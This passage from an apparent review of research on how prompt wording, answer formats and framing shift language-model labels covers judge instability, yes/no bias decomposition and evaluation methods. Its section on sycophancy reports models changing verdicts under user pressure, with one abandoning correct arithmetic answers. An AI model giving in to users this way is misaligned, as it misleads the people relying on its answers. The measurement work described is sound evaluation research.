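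Kappa makes some of the instability look worse than it is. As with alpha, a few changed labels lower it sharply when one label is rare, as a label for incomprehensible chatbot replies presumably is. On yes/no tasks, the original prompt's answer matched the majority across the five wordings in 94.7% of cases. On the scored tasks, it matched a majority in only 44%, partly because there was often no majority score. Fleiss' kappa also counts a change from 7 to 8 the same as a change from 1 to 10, though many users would not care about a one-point change.

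For the human baseline, ten annotators rated 650 items under the same prompts, with at least three annotators per item. Their kappa was 0.80. Subasic and colleagues also cite two earlier annotation studies in which rewording the guidelines lowered kappa by about 0.09 and 0.11, compared with an average drop of 0.52 for the models in their table. However, the researchers say they normalised the human kappa to a scale from 0 to 1. If they rescaled it from the usual range of −1 to 1, the ordinary value would be 0.60, and the gap between people and models would be much smaller. An annotator who saw the same item twice might also have remembered the first rating, whereas a model has no memory of its earlier ratings.

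It is also unclear how far the result extends to newer models. In the paper, GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 agree well on objective tasks and poorly on summaries, but agreement between two models doesn't show whether either is stable across wordings. *Brittlebench* tests this more directly, using questions with known answers. With the worst paraphrase for each test, accuracy fell by an average of 0.4 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Word-level noise, such as typing errors and odd spacing, reduced accuracy more, by 6.5 and 9.3 points respectively. Romanou and colleagues caution that the paraphrases came from a language model and may have made the questions easier by standardising the language.

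### Giving people the same variants

A human baseline can show that a change assumed to be harmless isn't. In *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, Li, Papay and Klinger (2025) sorted their changes in advance into neutral ones, which they expected not to affect people's answers, and sensitive ones, which they expected would. Neutral changes included synonyms, typing errors, capital letters and a new order of labels. Sensitive changes included replacing the labels, adding definitions and asking for a confidence score.

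Five open models each gave 100 answers for every combination of text and prompt. The researchers gave people two of the tasks, rating how offensive a text is and naming the emotion in it, with ten prompts each. Ten people answered each combination of text and prompt, and nobody saw more than one version of the instructions for the same task. The researchers measured the difference between two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the distributions are identical.

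| Change to the base prompt | Distance for people | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness: a different conjunction | 0.31 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| Offensiveness: labels in reverse order | 0.32 | 0.18 to 0.48 |
| Offensiveness: typing errors in the labels | 0.29 | 0.09 to 0.51 |
| Offensiveness: finer or coarser labels | 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.57 |
| Emotion: a different conjunction | 0.32 | 0.02 to 0.04 |
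| Emotion: typing errors in the labels | 0.34 | 0.14 to 0.35 |
| Emotion: synonyms for the labels | 0.44 | 0.35 to 0.48 |

The average distance is 0.32 for people and 0.22 for models, but this doesn't necessarily mean people are less stable, because two groups of ten people differ a good deal by chance. The rows for a changed conjunction give a rough idea of how much. For people, nearly every other change produces about the same distance as this trivial one, with the clear exception of replacing the emotion labels. The models gave 100 answers each, so chance produces much smaller distances for them, and typing errors or a reversed order of labels push several models far above that level.

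Li and colleagues say that new label sets affect both people and models, whereas typing errors and reversed label order affect people less. However, people's offensiveness ratings shifted significantly when the label order was reversed, and their emotion labels shifted significantly when the labels contained typing errors. These results also need some caution, because with 18 tests at the 5% level, about one would be significant by chance, and the tests assume that all answers are independent although each person labelled 20 texts.

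Replacing the labels changes what people have to decide, so the large shifts that follow aren't evidence of error by people or models. A model that kept its answers the same under finer labels would be ignoring the new options. When people and models both shift after an apparently equivalent rewording, the evaluator should first check whether the rewording changed the meaning. A shift in people's answers doesn't prove that the model's shift is justified, because people can also respond to presentation alone, as Tversky and Kahneman's participants did.

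### Does the scoring create the instability?

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from how researchers score answers. Some studies accept only an exact string, so "the second option" is marked wrong if the correct string is "B". Others compare the probabilities of the answer letters as the next token, even if the model would have begun its reply with something else. A new wording may therefore change only how the model expresses its answer and still cause the answer to be marked wrong.

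Researchers tested seven models on six sets of questions with 12 prompt templates. For the multiple-choice questions, they first scored four open models by the probabilities of the answer options. On one science test, the accuracy of Gemma 2, a small model from Google, ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. They then gave a judge model the question, the correct answer and the full reply, and asked whether the reply matched the correct answer. The standard deviation fell to half a percentage point, and the average correlation between the rankings of the four models under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

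This is a serious objection to older results, but accuracy can stay the same while individual answers change, as when a new wording corrects five answers and spoils five others. Hua and colleagues also had people check the answers to 50 questions per test under all 12 templates. For Gemma 2 on the science test, the verdict of right or wrong was the same under every template for 86% of the questions. Across all six tests, the figure was 73%.

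The newer studies avoid the objection to varying degrees. *Prompt Lottery* compares the judges' labels with each other, so it doesn't need to match free text to a correct answer, and its prompts ask for short answers such as "Yes" or "No". Li and colleagues discarded replies from which they could not extract a label, so bad formatting did not count as a changed opinion. However, they also dropped texts for which a model gave fewer than 100 usable answers in 500 attempts, so bad formatting could still bias the sample. In *Brittlebench*, models had to answer with the letter of an option, and some of the drop in accuracy might reflect failures to follow that format.

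Hua and colleagues' remedy is a judge model, the kind of system that Subasic and colleagues find unstable. The two results are compatible because deciding whether a reply matches a known answer is a fairly closed task, and human checks supported the judge's decisions. An open input has no known answer, so the evaluator has to compare the labels themselves. Reading a sample of the replies is still worthwhile, because it can show whether "Chess isn't a sport in the strict sense" was recorded as a plain "no".

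### Instructions that direct attention or assign a role

In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "A man is playing chess in the park" implies that the man is outdoors, rules out that he is asleep, and leaves open whether he is winning. *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) tested how instructions that emphasise one of these relations affect the model's decision.

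Each pair of sentences appeared four times, with the same three available labels but a different instruction each time. One instruction only asked for the relation between the sentences, while the others emphasised support, conflict or missing information. The table shows how often three small models correctly labelled the contradictory pairs.

| Emphasis of the instruction | Qwen3-4B | Mistral 7B | SmolLM2 1.7B |
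|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 19% | 29% |
| Support | 69% | 5% | 8% |
| Conflict | 97% | 45% | 45% |
| Missing information | 54% | 1% | 7% |

Qwen gave different labels under different instructions on 24% of all pairs, the lowest rate of the three models, and SmolLM2 did so on 57%. The labels generally shifted towards the one the instruction emphasised, but there were exceptions. For example, Mistral chose entailment slightly less often when the instruction emphasised support.

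Some of these changes were improvements. Mistral's overall accuracy rose from 62% to 71% when the instruction emphasised conflict, because it had been missing most contradictions. Labels from the base question should therefore not be assumed to be more accurate than labels from other framings. Asking a model to look for uncertainty is also a risky way to detect open inputs. When the instruction emphasised missing information, all three models chose neutral more often and missed many relations that the text settled.

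The experiment used a single wording for each emphasis, and the researchers say future work should paraphrase the instructions. Rewording alone changed the results in *Prompt Lottery*, so part of the difference between two emphases could come from the specific wording. Wording is unlikely to explain all of the difference, because the changes were in a consistent direction.

There is less evidence about roles. *Prompt Lottery* compared different ways of making the model a judge, such as "You are an expert evaluator" and "Act as a judge". Subasic and colleagues found that the choice had no consistent effect on how much different models agreed, but a role could move all the models towards the same label without changing their agreement. The two phrases also assign much the same role, so the contrast is small. *Brittlebench* includes personas in a group with emotional phrases and added explanations.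 The worst change in that group lowered accuracy by about 1.6 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 4.8 for GPT-5, but the averages don't separate out the effect of personas. A more informative test for chess would compare the roles of sports journalist and games historian, and state in both prompts that the ordinary meaning of "sport" applies.

### Questions that suggest an answer

A question can suggest an answer just by naming it. Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Framing QA*, built a test from 756 cases in law, medicine, finance and robotics. In one legal case, a person wants to sue a national chain in a small-claims court after the local branch has closed. The experts' correct category is "courts", and "consumer" is one of the wrong ones. The test suggests an answer at three levels:

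- At the *root* level, the question names a category, as in "Is this a consumer question?"
- At the *propositional* level, the question comes with a reason drawn from the case, such as the user's dissatisfaction with the shop.
- At the *global* level, the question begins with the reason and also names the category.

Multiple-choice questions allow a neutral baseline, because they can list all the categories without favouring any. Nine open models answered 55% to 62% of these neutral questions correctly. Accuracy was 70% to 90% when the question favoured the correct answer and 48% to 62% when it favoured a wrong one. For two of the nine models, misleading questions did not lower accuracy below the neutral baseline.

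Accuracy was lower when the question named a wrong category than when it only gave a misleading reason. It was 28% to 61% when the question only named a wrong category, and 35% to 59% when it also gave a misleading reason. With only a misleading reason, accuracy was 67% to 85%, which is unexpectedly higher than with neutral questions. This may be because the question still names the correct category, as it does in the published yes/no example. If the multiple-choice questions do the same, naming the correct category partly offsets the misleading reason, and the test understates the influence of reasons.

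The researchers also report strict accuracy, which credits a model with a case only if it answers every variant correctly. On yes/no questions, this was 0% for all nine models. A case has about 63 yes/no variants on average, so even a model that was right 95% of the time, with independent errors, would answer all 63 correctly in only about 4% of cases. The actual errors were far from independent. They clustered in particular cases, while models answered many variants of other cases correctly. The cases with clustered errors are worth rereading for someone studying open inputs.

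Some of these cases may themselves fit more than one category. A complaint against a retail chain could reasonably count as both a consumer matter and a court matter, but the test counts "yes" to the consumer question as an error. The scoring objection also applies. The models could produce only eight tokens for a yes/no answer, and a program then looked for an exact match, so a model that began by explaining itself would have failed whatever its answer was.

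Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, tested a narrower kind of framing in 14 judge models. For example, they asked whether a text was toxic and then whether it was non-toxic. A consistent judge gives opposite answers to the two questions. On average, GPT-5-mini, the most consistent model, contradicted itself in 5.7% of cases, while a LLaMA model with one billion parameters did so in 66%. These rates combine the influence of the property named in the question with any general preference for answering "yes" or "no". The study didn't report how often the judges changed their answers to an identical question, so much of a rate as low as 5.7% may come from variation between runs.

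An asker can also suggest an answer without naming one, by being a party to a dispute. Suppose two flatmates disagree about who should pay for a broken kettle. An evaluator can write one list of facts, tell the story in the first person from each side, and ask who is in the wrong. A third version, narrated by neither flatmate, serves as the base question. If the model blames the flatmate who isn't narrating in both first-person versions, its verdict depends on who is asking. Accounts written by two real flatmates would be more natural but harder to interpret, because each would probably leave out something inconvenient, and a model given different facts could legitimately reach a different verdict.

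### What a flip rate hides about deference

When a user openly disagrees, a model may reconsider, give in or keep its answer. Researchers usually measure this by the share of answers that change. This number combines several kinds of behaviour, as Huang and Zhang (2026) show in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear). Huang and Zhang asked eleven recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether the narrator's action was wrong or acceptable in each of 240 short moral stories.

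Each test replayed a conversation with a question, an answer the model had already given, a line from the user and a request to answer again. A matched control was identical except that it lacked the user's line. The effect of the line is

$$\Delta = \text{flip rate with the user's line} - \text{flip rate without it}$$

The subtraction is necessary because a model may change its answer when someone merely asks again. It applies the fixed-prompt baseline to a conversation.

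Some user lines stated the opposite verdict as an opinion, and others challenged the answer without offering a verdict. A fairly confident opinion affected GPT-5-mini more than any other model, raising its flip rate by 38 percentage points, but a mild challenge raised it by only 5. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the opinion added 13 points and the challenge added 22. Across ten of the models, the correlation between the rankings under opinions and under challenges was almost zero. A model that keeps its verdict when asked "Are you sure?" may therefore still change it when told "I think it was wrong", so an evaluator has to test both.

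The effect also depended on how consistent the model's own verdicts were, which the researchers had measured by sampling each model's verdict on each story 21 times. A fairly confident opinion moved the flip rate about 40 points more on stories where at least four of the 21 verdicts were in the minority than on stories where all 21 agreed. Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer in almost every test on its ten most divided stories, with an effect of 92 points, compared with 26 points over all stories. An average taken mostly from easy cases can make a model look much firmer than it is on the cases where its verdict is in doubt. Even on the stories where Sonnet 5 had given the same verdict 21 times, the opinion raised its flip rate by 17.5 points. Huang and Zhang point out that a model's divided verdicts are only indirect evidence that a story is open, because the division may be specific to that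 model.

The moral stories have no verified correct verdict, so the researchers added arithmetic problems in which a change of answer could be right or wrong. When the user expressed a fairly confident opinion, Claude Sonnet 4.6 abandoned wrong answers much more readily than correct ones. It often wrote out the calculation again when the user objected, and most of those new calculations reached the correct answer. Haiku 4.5 abandoned correct answers more readily than wrong ones. When it showed no new calculation, it changed its answer 98% of the time. A flip rate would count both models' changes the same way.

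An open input has no correct answer, so an evaluator can't use one to tell whether a model that changes its answer is correcting itself or giving in to the user. The evaluator can still check whether the new reply contains a reason that the earlier one lacked, and whether the model would accept the same reason from a user who held the opposite view. For chess, the evaluator can say "I think it's a sport" after the model has said no, and "I don't think it's a sport" after it has said yes. If the model changes its answer both times, it is following the user.

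## Separating the model's stance from the pull of the answer format

Suppose a model answers "no" to the prompt "Is chess a sport? Answer yes or no". The model may lean against calling chess a sport, but it may also favour the word "no", favour the last option, or tend to reject whatever a question proposes. Repeating the prompt can't show which explanation is right, because all four lead to the same answer.

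Reversing the question once helps only a little. A model that excludes chess should answer "yes" to "Is it false that chess is a sport? Answer yes or no". If it says "no" again, its two answers conflict, so something other than its view of chess affected at least one of them. But "no" is still both the last option and a rejection of what the question proposes, so the conflict doesn't show which pull caused it. Huang (2026) separated the pulls in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* by varying each one independently. The questions concern moral dilemmas, but the same design suits any choice between two categories.

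### Two questions with opposite answers

The design starts from a flip pair, such as the two chess questions above. Let $p_+$ be the probability that the model classes chess as a sport when "yes" means sport, and $p_-$ the probability that it does so when "no" means sport. Then

$$z = p_+ + p_- - 1 \qquad\qquad b = p_+ - p_-$$

The first number, $z$, is the category preference that remains after the reversal. It runs from −1 (never a sport) to 1 (always a sport). The second, $b$, is the pull of the answer format. It is positive when the format favours "yes" and negative when it favours "no".

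| How the model answers | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | $z$ | $b$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes chess as a sport both times | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Always says "yes" | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Always says "no" | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The first question alone can't distinguish the first two rows. A consistent model answers "yes" to exactly half of the questions in a balanced set of flip pairs. In general, the share of "yes" answers is $(1+b)/2$.

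In Huang's dilemmas, one course of action is based on weighing costs against benefits and the other on following a moral rule. The two prompts in the flip pair differ only in whether the question about an action begins "Do you approve" or "Do you oppose". A positive $z$ means the model favours the cost–benefit course.

### The answer word, its position and the verdict

Huang also reversed the printed order of the answers, which turns each flip pair into four prompts. With "yes or no", a preference for the word "yes" and a preference for the first option push the answer in the same direction. With "no or yes", they push in opposite directions:

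$$b_{\text{yes first}} = \text{word} + \text{position} \qquad\qquad b_{\text{no first}} = \text{word} - \text{position}$$

The average of the two contrasts is therefore the pull of the word, and half their difference is the pull of the position. A positive position pull favours the first option.

For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, $b$ was −0.91 in the usual order, with −0.70 from the word and −0.21 from the position. The model therefore said "no" about 95% of the time to questions that a consistent model would answer "yes" and "no" equally often. The formulas give a contrast of −0.48 for "no or yes", so testing only one order would have given the right direction for the effect but a badly wrong size.

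The word term still combines two influences, because "yes" is both a particular word and the answer that accepts whatever the question proposes. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with letters, as in "A for yes or B for no", and swapped which letter meant yes. The combinations of verb, letter assignment and printed order give eight prompts. Averaging over all eight cancels the model's stance and its preferences for a letter or a position, leaving its *verdict attachment*, the tendency to accept what the question proposes. Rotating "yes" and "no" through every position can't isolate this tendency, because "yes" always accepts the proposal.

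### Measuring stance on a graded scale

The flip pair cancels the pull of the format on average, but $z$ still comes from yes/no answers. Huang therefore estimated the model's stance, θ, from ratings. In one prompt, the model rates how morally acceptable a course of action is on a scale from 0 to 10. Other prompts use a scale from 0 to 100, swap the ends of the scale, or have the model rate whether the action is right or whether one should do it. Each prompt has a counterpart about the alternative course. There are 24 such conditions, and θ is the average rescaled rating of the cost–benefit course minus that of the alternative. It is 0 when the model rates both courses equally and 1 when it gives the cost–benefit course the highest rating and the alternative the lowest.

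An evaluator could do the same for chess by asking how well it fits the category "sport" and how well it fits "not a sport". One rating question isn't enough, because ratings also depend on the wording. For a single dilemma, the stance typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms of the rating question. In the median configuration, differences between identical runs accounted for only about 10% of that variance. Asking the same question a hundred times would therefore leave most of the error, while asking it in several forms averages some of it out.

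### Why a flip rate depends on the items

Huang links the ratings to the yes/no answers with a curve:

$$p_\pm = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The logistic function σ turns log-odds into a probability, so the log-odds of choosing the cost–benefit course are $(\theta + m)/s$ under one question and $(\theta - m)/s$ under the other. The *framing susceptibility* $m$ is the shift that the form of the question produces, measured in the same units as the stance $\theta$. The *decisiveness* $s$ is the width of the transition from one choice to the other. Despite the name, a more decisive model has a smaller $s$.

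This example uses a model with $m = 0.1$ and two items, with stances of 0 and 0.6. The last column gives the chance that two answers, one to each question, put the item in different categories.

| $s$ | θ | $p_+$ | $p_-$ | $b$ | Chance of conflicting answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 53% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 99% |
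| 0.02 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0% |

The question shifts the log-odds of both items by the same amount, which is 1 when $s$ is 0.2 and 10 when $s$ is 0.02. But the item at 0.6 starts so far from a tie that the shift barely changes its probabilities. Because of this *saturation*, it is hard to tell from probabilities close to 0 or 1 how much the form of the question affects the model.

A flip rate therefore depends on which items the evaluator chose. The same model with $s = 0.2$ would have an average $b$ of 0.24 on a test of items at θ = 0, and 0.05 on a test of items at θ = 0.6. If the evaluator compares the most probable label under each question, as at temperature 0, the label changes exactly when θ lies between −0.1 and 0.1, whatever the value of $s$, so the flip rate is the share of items in that range.

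The baseline is again how often repeated answers to the same question would conflict. In the first row of the table, this is 47%, so only 6 of the 53 percentage points come from changing the question. In the third row, it is about 1%, so nearly all of the 99% comes from the change.

Decisiveness and temperature both affect how sharply the answers switch, so they are easy to confuse. Huang compared them in two open models, Nemotron 3 Nano and a Qwen 3.6 model, whose token probabilities anyone can read. The sampled answers matched those probabilities at an effective temperature of about 1.0 for the first model and 0.9 for the second, close to the experiment's setting of 1. The fitted $s$ was between 0.27 and 0.30, and it roughly halved when the models reasoned before answering. So $s$ describes how sharply a model turns its graded stance into a verdict, before the software samples a token.

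### What the crossed questions found

The full experiment used 20 dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. Huang ran the models with different reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and about 1.35 million trials. Every trial was a fresh conversation at temperature 1. The main results cover 18 dilemmas, because some models refused to answer two about veterinary medicine.

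The table shows results for six configurations without reasoning. The second column gives $b$ with "yes" printed first, the next two split $b$ into its parts, and the last gives results from the separate test with letters.

| Model | Ordinary contrast | Word | Position | Verdict attachment with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
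| Claude Opus 5 | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.01 | +0.01 | 0.00 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 has by far the largest ordinary contrast, but very little of it remains when letters replace the words. Luna's ordinary contrast is close to zero, which would normally look like consistency, but with letters it accepted the question's proposal about 71% of the time, whether the question was about approving or opposing. The result was similar when Huang replaced A and B with numbers or plus and minus signs.

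Another of Huang's tests casts doubt on the idea that Luna's verdict attachment was also present in the ordinary questions but was cancelled there by a bias against the word "yes". That explanation requires a bias against affirmative words, but Luna leaned towards "I do" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", with their meanings swapped in half the prompts. Some of the attachment may also come from translating a verdict into a letter.

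The attachment also depends on how the evaluator reverses the question. Another experiment reversed it by asking about the opposite action instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". Luna's attachment with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, with a confidence interval that included zero, and a pull towards "no" of −0.29 appeared in the ordinary word term. The +0.42 therefore applies to Luna with the verbs "approve" and "oppose", and may not carry over to other questions.

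Letter labels can also bias the answer. Without reasoning, Opus 5 had a pull of 0.32 when choosing between letters and only 0.01 when choosing between 1 and 2. An evaluator who always made A stand for "sport" would have counted the model's preference between the letters as a view about chess.

One objection to the whole design is that someone who is neutral about an action can honestly answer "no" to both "Do you approve?" and "Do you oppose?", so a negative $b$ might reflect neutrality instead of a preference for a word. Huang's best reply is that Sonnet 4.5 rejected both proposals less consistently when the same two verbs came with arbitrary labels, whereas a neutral respondent would presumably have kept rejecting both. With those labels, its verdict term was between −0.13 and +0.07, depending on the labels used. The objection still matters for open inputs, where "neither" may be a reasonable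 answer. The chess pair with "true" and "false" only reduces the problem, since some philosophers hold that a borderline statement is neither true nor false.

The −0.91 calls for some caution because only 736 of the 1,728 planned sets of four prompts had four answers that could count as "yes" or "no", and answers were missing more often for some forms of the question than for others.

### When a small contrast means robustness

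Estimating $m$ and $s$ helps explain why three configurations had almost no ordinary contrast. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning had 17 of 18 dilemmas near a tie, where the form of the question has the most effect, yet its word susceptibility was only −0.03. Huang calls this genuine robustness, although the interval from −0.12 to +0.09 does not rule out an effect as large as the one in the worked example. The robustness also applies only to the ordinary yes/no questions, since the model had +0.22 with letters.

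Gemini 3 Flash had only three dilemmas near a tie, so saturation hid most of any effect. The fit suggests that a pull towards "no" and a pull towards the first option opposed each other. For Opus 5 at maximum reasoning, $s$ was about 0.03, so the model switched almost abruptly, and the 18 dilemmas barely measure how susceptible it is. More dilemmas close to its tie would be enough to measure this.

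Huang also tested whether the fitted values predict results on other items. Huang used the curve, Haiku 4.5's answers to the original dilemmas, and its ratings of ten new ones to predict a word pull of −0.44 and a position pull of −0.37. The observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. The predicted averages were close to the observed ones, but the predictions for individual dilemmas correlated only weakly with the outcomes (0.20 for the word and 0.39 for the position). For the position, reusing the old average of −0.33 would have been more accurate. The curve explains why the choice of items matters, but it does not reliably predict whether a particular item will flip.

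### The effect of reasoning

Reasoning before the answer reduced the largest contrasts. Sonnet 4.5's contrast went from −0.91 to −0.22 with a reasoning budget of 8,000 tokens, and Opus 5's went from −0.32 to −0.04 at maximum effort.

More reasoning effort reduced some parts but not others. In Sonnet 4.6, maximum effort reduced the position pull from −0.13 to −0.02, while the word pull stayed at about −0.15. In Luna, the ordinary contrast stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at every effort level, but the verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22. The ordinary contrast alone would not have shown that improvement. GPT-5.4 mini got worse, going from +0.01 without reasoning to +0.19 at low effort, then partly recovered to +0.11 at high effort.

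Reasoning can also make a model more abrupt. When Haiku 4.5 reasoned, its word susceptibility shrank from −0.42 to −0.17, so fewer dilemmas lay in the range where the question changes the most probable answer. But its $s$ also fell, from 0.38 to 0.14, so the ratio of the two hardly changed. Within the narrower range, the form of the question influenced the answer about as much as before, so reasoning may give an open input there a firmer answer without making that answer less dependent on the form.

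Asking a model to reason doesn't guarantee that it will. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 used no reasoning tokens in 96.5% of calls and Sonnet 5 used none in 99.1%. Even with a budget of 8,000 tokens, Sonnet 4.6 used a median of seven. A comparison between "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" means little unless it reports how many reasoning tokens the model used.

### Letting the model answer in its own words

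If the answer format causes the problem, one remedy is to remove it. In the free-text part of the experiment, the model said in its own words what it would do, without using yes, no or a letter. A second model then read the response and recorded which course of action the first model chose, or that it chose neither. Huang calls this transcription. The second model only has to understand the answer, not judge the dilemma itself.

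Two judge models, one from the Claude family and one from the GPT family, transcribed about 23,000 responses from 21 of the 23 configurations. They agreed on 99.3% of the responses that both scored, and every disagreement was over whether the response had chosen a course at all. Changing the order or names of the judges' options didn't reverse any decision. Across the dilemmas, the transcribed choices had a median correlation of 0.87 with θ, and correlated equally well with $z$ from the balanced yes/no questions.

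Agreement among the three methods is good evidence that they measure much the same preference. It doesn't show that the preference is right, or that the dilemmas have only one defensible answer. Both judges recorded the same definite choice in 97.5% of responses, but at least one of the prompts began with "You must decide", and all of them came from a task about choosing a course of action. Letting the model answer such prompts in free text removes the answer code but still forces a choice. For an open input such as chess, the prompt should allow the model to accept both categories, and the transcriber should be able to record that.

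The boundary between choosing and not choosing is also where transcription is least reliable. Huang checked a deliberately difficult set of 120 responses without seeing the judges' decisions, and agreed with the GPT judge on 78%. Almost all the disagreement was about whether the response had made a choice. This boundary matters more for open inputs than it did for the dilemmas, because many honest answers to open inputs will hedge.

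### Earlier findings of a preference for "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that language models tend to answer "no" to moral dilemmas, so their advice changes when the question is reworded. Huang took 19 of the 20 stories from their study unchanged. The newer results confirm a strong pull towards "no" in some models, but Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 mini, both at low effort, leaned towards "yes", by 0.12 and 0.19.

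People answering surveys tend to agree with a statement whatever it says, which researchers call acquiescence bias. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) expected models to do the same, the opposite of what Cheung and colleagues found. Braun tested five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, on legal texts in English, German and Polish. A neutral prompt named two options, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other prompts asked whether the first option was correct, whether the model agreed with it, or whether the model disagreed with it.

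In English, all five models chose the second option more often when it was worded as "no". GPT-4o chose it 1,265 times out of 3,394 under the neutral prompt and answered "no" 2,145 times to the plain yes/no question. Four of the five models also answered "no" to the *disagree* question more often than they had chosen the second option under the neutral prompt. Braun concluded that the models favour "no" whether it means agreement or disagreement. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern.

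The second comparison doesn't support that conclusion. "No" to the disagree question means the *first* option, so the natural baseline is how often the model chose the first option under the neutral prompt. Against that baseline, all five models said "no" less often than expected. Treating the agree and disagree questions as a flip pair also shows a pull towards "yes" in four of the models. From Braun's counts, $b$ is between +0.20 and +0.30 for those four and −0.02 for GPT-4o.

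In the English results, answers shifted from the first option to the second under every rewording. One possible cause is that the neutral prompt always listed the first option first, which would raise its count if the models favoured that position. Braun didn't vary the order, so the data can't confirm this. The study illustrates why the word, the position and the meaning need separate tests.

### Six languages and negative questions

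*Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) extended the approach to eight models and six languages, with up to 105 short moral stories per language and 1.1 million replies in total. The models included recent ones such as GPT-6.1 sol and Claude Opus 5. Each question had two versions, for example one asking whether an act was wrong and the other whether it was right.

In plain yes/no questions, every model favoured "no" in every language tested, by 0.11 on average. This study halves the difference between the two versions, so the figure corresponds to a $b$ of about −0.22. When the models chose between two lettered propositions, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" and "I support what Elsa did", they slightly preferred the one listed second, by 0.05 (also a halved difference).

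They also preferred the proposition containing the term named in the question, by 0.08. Asking "Is chess a sport?" and then offering the statements "Chess is a sport" and "Chess is not a sport" might therefore favour the first statement, and swapping the order of the statements wouldn't cancel the effect. The evaluator would also need a question that names the other category, such as "Is chess a mere pastime?", with matching statements.

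Negative questions also make "yes" and "no" ambiguous. A person who disagrees can answer "Do you not agree?" with either word. Huang and colleagues had the models begin a sentence with yes or no, and compared that first word with the judgment in the rest of the sentence. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions. For negative questions, they conflicted in 31.3% of replies under a fixed rule that "yes" affirms the term named in the question.

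The judgments in the sentences remained stable. Across stories, they correlated at 0.94 with judgments from unrestricted sentences, while the first words correlated with their own sentences at only 0.67. Most of the apparent flips after a negative question were therefore errors in reading the answer, not changes in the model's judgment. No fixed rule for interpreting the first word would correct these errors, even within English. After "Don't you think…?", "yes" almost always affirmed the term in the question, but after "Do you not agree…?" or "Do you not oppose…?" it did so in only about 22% of cases.

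Huang and colleagues recommend either reading the model's whole sentence or using full propositions as options and balancing the order and wording of the question. The two methods gave similar results, with a median correlation of 0.92, but reading the whole sentence is better for open inputs because asking for a letter loses hedged answers. About 15% of the free sentences took both sides, added conditions or took no position, compared with about 1% of the answers to lettered propositions.

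### How far the measurements carry over

Huang's estimates come from 18 moral dilemmas, most of them taken from published materials that the models may have seen in training. The multilingual study has more stories but also concerns morality. A model may respond differently when it classifies a game or a legal clause, so an evaluator should measure the answer format's pulls again for each new task. An evaluator who can run only a few prompts per item could start with the four that combine each direction of the question with each printed order, and add letters if the ordinary contrast looks suspiciously small.

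The graded scale has its own biases. Huang left out 24 rating questions whose scales ran from negative to positive numbers, because survey research shows that negative numbers push people's ratings upwards. Including them would have changed little, but other biases may affect all the remaining questions in the same direction, and averaging can't remove those. The curve also assumes that two equally rated courses of action would tie in the verdict, and that the form of the question shifts every dilemma by the same amount. The weak predictions for individual dilemmas suggest that the second assumption is only roughly true.

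The pulls can also change over time, even when the model's name stays the same. Between June and August 2026, a measure of Sonnet 4.6's preference for a printed position shrank from −0.18 to −0.09 on the same prompts, while its contrast between "approve" and "oppose" stayed at −0.27. Huang couldn't identify the cause. An evaluator who used the June measurement to correct August answers might therefore overcorrect. Evaluators should repeat a few of the original prompts before combining old and new answers.

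## How earlier questions, answers and examples change the next label

Huang started a fresh conversation for every trial, so no earlier answer could affect the next one. In many real uses, though, a model may label a hundred texts in one conversation, or the prompt may include a few labelled examples before the text to classify. The label for chess may then depend on what the model has just written about chess, or on whether the last example was poker or ballet.

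### Asking in both orders, or fixing the first answer

One way to test for sequence effects comes from opinion polling. In September 1997, Gallup asked Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice President Al Gore were honest and trustworthy. Half the respondents answered about Clinton first, and the other half about Gore first. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, gives the results:

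| | Rated honest when asked about first | Rated honest when asked about second |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 50% | 57% |
| Gore | 68% | 60% |

Each man's rating moved towards the other's, and the gap between them shrank from 18 points to 3.

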